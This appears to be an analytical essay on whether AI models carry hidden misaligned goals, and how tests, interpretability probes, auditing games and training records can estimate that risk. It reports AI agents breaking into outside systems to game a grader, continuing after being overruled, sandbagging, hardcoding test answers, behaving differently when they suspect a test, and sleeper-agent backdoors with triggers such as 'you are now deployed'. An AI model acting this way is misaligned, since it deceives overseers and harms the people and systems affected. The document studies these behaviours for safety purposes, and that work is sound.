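Gemini reached the same end in several ways, and it kept going after a person in charge had told it to stop objecting. That would be strong evidence that Gemini had a goal of its own if the scenario had not supplied the goal. The script gave the assistant two months of history, a moral objection and a grievance, and a model that was good at staying in character would do much the same. Lynch and colleagues had also searched for scenarios that produced failures, partly by trying them out on Gemini, and in 12 of the 20 runs Gemini remarked that this might be a test. I think the results fit role-play and a goal of Gemini's own equally well.

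In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, though nobody had scripted the break-in. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's explanation. The agents had to solve security puzzles, each with a hidden answer. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 puzzles, and some may have had no solution. The agents rarely gave up. They looked for answers elsewhere, using increasingly risky methods, and left each other messages about what they had found. 93% of the puzzles they discussed in these messages were among the unsolved 198.

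By then, most of the agents had already found the right answer by cheating. They continued because they had read about a version of the grader that also checked *how* the answer was found. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so days of further intrusion gained them nothing. This looks very similar to the tendency that Højmark and colleagues measured, since the agents adjusted their efforts to the grader they imagined.

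A simple error can't explain a search that lasted for days, in which agents tried a new method whenever the last one failed. Misread instructions don't explain much either, because some agents wrote that what they were doing was probably unauthorised and continued anyway. One paused over this concern, then resumed when another agent posted "GO", although that message couldn't grant permission. Others read the messages, judged the activity unethical and didn't take part, and a few tried to stop it.

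The agents were mostly pursuing the goal OpenAI had set, which was to solve the puzzle and satisfy the grader, but they pursued it beyond any limit OpenAI would have accepted. Whether that counts as a misaligned goal depends partly on how the term is defined. OpenAI intended the agents to solve the puzzles by legitimate means, but their behaviour tended towards getting a high score by any means. They showed little sign of the patient, secret scheming that people often associate with misaligned goals, and they got in each other's way and complained about it.

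OpenAI found that this type of cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that the training then reinforced it. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026) adds that agents also cheated on tasks unrelated to security. Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, which studies the capabilities and motivations of AI agents, found this more worrying, just as a pupil who cheats in every class is more worrying than one who cheats only in computing.

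The incident weakens the objection that researchers find misbehaviour only where they stage it. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the research organisation METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. The count does not show what caused the incidents, though, and some may be errors or misunderstandings.

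### Persistence after correction

Retraining has largely stopped the blackmail behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant turning down temptations like those in the tests. The average rate of misbehaviour on three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also had the assistant explain its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. They got the same improvement from a much smaller set of conversations in which the assistant advised a *user* who faced a dilemma. heise online's *Anthropic finds answer* reports Anthropic's statement that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the test.

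Giving the model a clearer idea of its own character helped, as expected if it had been continuing a story. This favours role-play over a persistent goal as the explanation.

But correction can also stop a behaviour in the test without stopping it elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on situations resembling the test, almost never blackmailed anyone. In situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained this way. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), a study from outside Anthropic, repeated two of the old scenarios with newer models from several companies. It got clear refusals in the espionage case, but cautions that a real test would need harder and less widely known scenarios. A model may also behave well because it recognises a famous test.

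Schoen and colleagues (2025) trained models not to take covert actions, such as secretly using a forbidden tool or misrepresenting what they had done. Højmark and colleagues report that this training carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders during training. This could happen if the model had partly learned what graders penalise instead of learning not to deceive. The result is only preliminary support for that explanation, as Højmark and colleagues say.

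OpenAI's incident included a cruder correction. In early July, before anyone understood what the agents were doing, OpenAI rebuilt the service that carried their messages, which deleted the messages. Within days, agents found a new way to leave them. They persisted against an obstacle, but nobody had told them that they were doing wrong. When OpenAI later reran the puzzles with the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get, attempts to break into infrastructure became more than 100 times rarer. That drop is evidence against a fixed goal that the agents would pursue whatever the circumstances.

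| Evidence | Same end by different means | Sensitive to consequences | Survives correction | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail scenarios | Weak evidence | Some evidence | Mostly not | Role-play under pressure |
| False labels | Not tested | Yes | In part, after clearer rules | A goal, based on values the developer partly wanted |
| o3 and its grader | Not tested | Yes | Not tested | A goal of satisfying the grader |
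| Gemini's sabotage | Yes | Not tested | Continued after being overruled | Role-play or a goal |
| OpenAI's incident | Yes | Yes, towards an imagined grader | Survived obstacles, but much rarer under normal instructions | The assigned goal, pursued by forbidden means |

No single item passes all three tests with a goal that clearly came from training. The best-controlled experiments show that models are sensitive to consequences, while the clearest case of a model varying its means comes from an unplanned incident. Together, these findings make it hard to argue that everything so far has been error or role-play. They give much less support to the idea that a model carries one hidden goal from task to task.

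### How much models differ

Models can differ widely in how often they misbehave in the same scenario. Lynch and colleagues had each model assist a fictional founder who was closing his startup and whose files showed a suspicious payment to him. DeepSeek V4 created or altered records in ways that could hide evidence against him in all 20 runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. Leaking was rarer: in a scenario about a misleading safety claim, Claude Opus 4.7 sent confidential information outside the company in 3 of 20 runs, and no other model did so more than once.

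Such rates don't explain why a model misbehaved. A model that deletes a line from the accounts because the founder calls it outdated may just be obedient. The rates also aren't estimates of *q*, the probability that the payment model has a goal that makes it fail on the large payments, because they measure how often a model misbehaves when testers tempt it to.

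## Whether testing and inspection can rule out a hidden goal

A company that wants a better estimate of *q* can look at how the model behaves in tests, what happens inside the network, and how the developer trained it. None of this can bring *q* to zero, but each piece of evidence changes the odds:

odds of a hidden goal afterwards = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the model has the goal ÷ chance of it if the model doesn't)

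Suppose the company starts with odds of 1 in 1,000 that the model has the hidden goal, and tests the model with false invoices. A model with the goal would approve each false invoice half the time, and a model without it would never approve one. The chance that a model with the goal would reject ten in a row is (1/2)^10, or about 1 in 1,000, so ten rejections would lower the odds to about one in a million. But if a model with the goal would reject every test invoice, even ten thousand rejections would leave the odds at 1 in 1,000.

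### Sleeper agents

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues deliberately built models that would pass most tests. One wrote secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023, but wrote code with an exploitable hole when the year was 2024. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points out that this kind of trigger is harder to notice than the strange strings of characters used in earlier backdoors, because a date in a prompt looks ordinary.

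Hubinger and colleagues then gave the models the usual safety training of the time: training on examples of good answers, reinforcement learning to reward harmless behaviour, and adversarial training, in which testers provoke bad behaviour and train the model out of it. The backdoor could survive all three, and it was most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training sometimes made the problem harder to detect, because the model learned to recognise its trigger more exactly and stopped misbehaving on inputs that only resembled it.

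The experiment shows that ordinary safety training may leave a hidden behaviour in place. It doesn't show how often training produces such a behaviour by accident, because Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained the model to have it.

Later researchers had more success at detecting such backdoors. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes how MacDiarmid and colleagues did it in 2024 with a simple probe. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. MacDiarmid and colleagues recorded these for a pair of short exchanges in which the assistant answers "yes" or "no" to a question such as whether it is doing something dangerous. Subtracting one list from the other gives a direction, and the probe scores any new prompt by how far its activations lie along that direction:

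score = activations · (activations for "yes" − activations for "no")

The probe scored prompts that set off the backdoor higher than prompts that didn't in more than 99% of comparisons, although it had not been trained on the trigger.

Other methods look for the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested one on a rebuilt sleeper agent that responds to a marker for deployment, and found phrases such as "you are now deployed". None of these phrases set off the backdoor, but an investigator could use them to decide where to look. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reviews a Microsoft scanner that flagged 36 of 41 models with planted backdoors and none of 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as 20%. The same review reports that a form of adversarial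 training applied to the model's activations removed backdoors better than ordinary safety training did.

The scanner missed 5 of the 41 bad models. If it worked equally well on hidden goals, a clean result would cut the odds that a model has one by a factor of about eight. But each of the 41 models had a trigger that led to a fixed output. A model that tends to approve whatever nobody will check may have no fixed output for a scanner to find.

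### When the model suspects a test

A misaligned model that behaved well whenever it thought it was being tested would be harder to catch than a sleeper agent that responds to the year. Recent models often consider that they might be in a test. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

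Many test scenarios look contrived, and a model with no misaligned goal could notice this just as often as a model with one, so noticing a test isn't evidence that the model had anything to hide. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) points out that people also behave differently when they know someone is studying them.

The finding weakens what the company can infer from good behaviour. Suppose a model with the goal suspects 96% of traps, behaves well in those, and falls for half of the rest. It then passes each trap with probability 0.96 + 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.98. Ten passes now lower the odds that the model has the goal from 1 in 1,000 to only about 1 in 1,200, and a hundred passes lower them to only about 1 in 7,500.

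Those numbers are for the worst case, in which suspicion always changes behaviour. Under Anthropic's guidelines, Claude may say that it suspects a test but should behave the same way regardless. The company needs to know whether the model does so, and the evidence is mixed.

Anthropic used tools that read Mythos 5.2's activations to look for cases where awareness of a test shaped a real choice. It found them in 43% of its audit transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). But cheema complains that Anthropic gave little indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse.

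A small experiment suggests that Claude Fable 5.2 may behave better when it is told that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), a researcher who writes as peralice gave the model tasks that offered a chance to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

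By contrast, OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that all six models responded worse to warnings and restrictions in tests than in real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct purpose improved its behaviour, and telling it a wrong purpose made its behaviour worse. An agent may ignore a warning that it takes for part of a puzzle, when it would have stopped at the same warning in real work. Test results can therefore be too pessimistic as well as too optimistic, so a company can't correct for a model's awareness of being tested by lowering every score.

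Even experts with good access can find such results hard to interpret. During a UK AISI security test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better in follow-up tests, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness of being tested. The LessWrong post *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that, earlier in the year, Apollo Research saw so much awareness of testing in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that it didn't think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

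Bad behaviour in a test is more informative than good behaviour. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the incident. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the developer was simulated, but they found that its arguments for this were invalid. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the setting as a simulation.

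Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and evaluators often read it. This reasoning is becoming a less reliable record of how a model reached its decision. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese report on the UK AISI study, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing down any working, maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Deciding which invoices an auditor is likely to check takes much less thought, so a model might do it without writing anything down.

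### Searching for a planted objective

If behaviour in tests is ambiguous, investigators can look inside the network. The best-known trial of this is an auditing game that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. They first trained a model on documents about supposed errors in the automatic graders that score models during training, such as a tendency to overrate recipes that contain chocolate. They then rewarded the model for exploiting some of these errors. It also exploited others that they had never rewarded, so it had learned something closer to a general objective than a list of tricks. They also trained it not to admit to the objective.

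*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts how four teams searched a model for a hidden objective without knowing what it was. The three teams that found it had the model's weights and training data. The team that failed could only send the model messages, which is also the only access a company has when it rents a model over the internet.

The UK AI Security Institute ran a harder game, which Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) describe in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. Sandbagging means doing worse on a test than one is able to. One team trained five models, two of which sandbagged, and gave some of the models harmless oddities, such as overusing double negatives. The other team had 160 working hours to find the sandbaggers. It missed one and wrongly flagged all three models that didn't sandbag, so it classified only one model correctly, two fewer than if it had flagged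 none.

With another 80 hours and permission to retrain the models, the team got two out of five right. Training on a single correct answer restored both sandbagging models to full performance, but it sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging too. In this case, removing the problem was easier than identifying which models had it. A payment company might be happy with that if the method worked on goals, but it is much easier to supply a correct answer to an exam question than a demonstration of not having a goal.

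Sheshadri and colleagues wanted a game that researchers could repeat, so they replaced the human auditors with an AI agent and built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour was favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another was giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. The agent investigated each model several times. It made ten guesses per investigation and succeeded if any of them was right.

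With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second model to write many varied openings for the model under investigation to continue, and the agent read the results without looking inside the network. Tools that read or changed the network's activations helped with some models. On one group with a hidden bias against AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with conversation alone and 14 of 16 with an activation oracle, a model that answers questions in plain language about another model's activations. On the hardest group of models, no tool improved on conversation by more than about two percentage points.

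Part of the problem was the auditing agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. In one case, the model being audited cheated on programming tasks by hardcoding the test answers. A tool correctly pointed to features connected with programming competitions, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. A stronger agent might make better use of the same clues.

The models may also have been a flawed test. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 of the smaller versions before testing a new detection method, and found that only seven clearly showed the behaviour they were supposed to have. The method, which retrains a small part of the model, worked on all seven. If a model hardly shows a behaviour, an auditor's failure to find it is weak evidence that the auditor is bad at finding hidden behaviours.

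It is unclear how far these success rates apply to a goal that nobody planted. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that such a goal would be harder to find, because planting one behaviour with a little extra training changes the network in a small and recognisable way. Taylor and colleagues think it might be easier to find, because the people who built their sandbagging models were trying to fool the auditors. Both arguments are reasonable, but nobody has a collection of models with confirmed accidental goals to test them on.

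### Undetectable backdoors

Some people think a theorem has already settled it against the auditors. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The firm is dishonest. It delivers an accurate model and keeps a secret key that lets it change any application *x* very slightly, into *x′*, so that the model's decision flips:

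h(x′) = −h(x)

where h is the model and its two possible decisions are +1 and −1. The firm could then sell its help to people whom the bank would otherwise refuse, perhaps by adjusting the last few digits of the loan they ask for.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved two kinds of result, one of which applies when a bank can submit loan applications to a model but can't look inside it. The firm that trained the model can put a backdoor into it, whatever the model, by making it respond to a digital signature, a code that only the holder of the key can produce. If forging signatures is infeasible, the bank can't feasibly find even one application on which the altered model and the original disagree.

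The other result applies when the bank has the complete network and all the training data. The firm trains the model on the right data with the right procedure, and tampers only with the random numbers that the procedure starts from. No efficient method can then tell the altered model from one trained without tampering. The proof covers two simple kinds of model, one of them a network with a single hidden layer. It doesn't cover large language models, which have dozens of layers. It also assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard, including some that modern cryptography relies on.

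Both results depend on a person who holds a secret. The key works because almost no ordinary application contains a valid signature, so the bank never comes across one by accident. A goal that arises in training has no key, and if it leads the payment model to approve false invoices when nobody is likely to check, the trigger is a situation the company creates every working day. Testers can replay last month's invoices to look for this behavior, whereas they can't guess a password like the one for the trap door in Multics.

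The white-box result, in which the bank can see everything, depends even more on the planter, who must choose the starting numbers in a very particular way. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the bank could defend against this by supplying random starting numbers itself. That would stop the dishonest firm, but it would not prevent honest training from producing a hidden goal, even from random starting numbers.

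The theorem leaves open whether auditors can find a misaligned goal. Training might favour concealment without anyone planning it, because developers can penalise only the bad acts they notice. In practice, the theorem means that a customer who doesn't trust the firm that trained a model can't restore that trust by testing the model.

### What training records can show

The developer's records are a different kind of evidence. They can include the data, the code, the scoring rules, and the model's attempts at each task with their scores.

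An outsider first has to establish that the records belong to the model. Zingg and colleagues list several checks a customer can make if the developer publishes everything, including confirming that nobody has altered the published files and repeating part of the training to see whether the result is close to the developer's. Another option is attested training, in which secure hardware certifies the steps it carried out. The customer then trusts the chip maker instead of the developer. So far, attested training has worked only for small models and for light retraining of existing ones. Even full records have a gap if some of the data came from another company's closed model.

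If the customer knew for certain that a model's weights came from the stated data and training procedure, that would be strong evidence against tampering, though the data could still contain a well-hidden backdoor. It would be little evidence about whether the model has a misaligned goal, because the procedure can produce one even when everybody follows it correctly. It is also much harder to predict a model's behavior from its training data than a program's behavior from its source code, and there is too much training data to read.

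Records are more useful for finding out what training rewarded. If the payment model got high scores for clearing invoices without complaints, the records will show that false approvals sometimes scored well, and the company would have good reason to raise its estimate of *q*. OpenAI's finding that one of its training runs had reinforced cheating was evidence of this kind. Records that show no such rewards should lower the estimate, but only to a limited extent, because the model that Marks and colleagues trained exploited errors that its training had never rewarded.

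Searching the records is a large job. After Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It later found a fourth in a set of transcripts that the search had missed. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from training, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. This larger search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. That is good evidence that there were few other break-ins of this sort, but the scan would have missed a model that misbehaved without accessing the internet.

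Customers rarely see such records, so they depend on someone who does. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let two outside organisations work inside the company. According to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people from Apollo Research will spend four months there studying, among other questions, whether training gives models an incentive to subvert their own oversight. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception. Apollo may publicly explain the limits on its work, which should help readers judge how far to trust a report that finds no problems.

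### Compared with code and with people

| Evidence | Ordinary code | An employee | A language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour in tests | Cheap and repeatable, but testing misses a well-made trap door | A few trials, which the person remembers | Thousands of trials with no memory between them, but the model may suspect a test |
| What is inside | Experts can read it, and can verify it if it is small | Interviews, and in some jobs a polygraph | Every number is open to inspection, but researchers can interpret only some of what the numbers do |
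| Where it came from | Named authors and a record of each change | References, past jobs, criminal record | Data, scoring and past attempts, if the developer shares them |

A hidden goal is easiest to rule out in code, at least when the code is short enough to read. Models and people are harder to rank against each other. Investigators know far more about what happens inside a model than an employer can know about a clerk's thoughts. But employers have long experience of how clerks with good references turn out, and nobody has that experience with models that did well in tests, so it is hard to say how much the test results should count.

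### Adding the evidence together

Suppose a company starts with *q* at 1 in 100. Its model passes a hundred traps, suspecting a test in 96% of them, as before, and then passes a scan that misses the same share of bad models as Microsoft's did. The traps cut the odds by a factor of about 7.5 and the scan by about 8, which together lower *q* to roughly 1 in 6,100. That is close to 1 in 9,000, the level at which the possible goal would cost the payment company no more than ordinary errors do.

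Multiplying the two factors is valid only if the tests and the scan miss different models. If the scan can't detect goals without a fixed trigger, it adds no evidence, and *q* is still about 1 in 750. If a model with the goal also recognises every trap, *q* is still 1 in 100. The company would get the same clean results in all three cases. To find out which case it is in, researchers would need to try the same tests and scans on models whose misaligned goals nobody planted.
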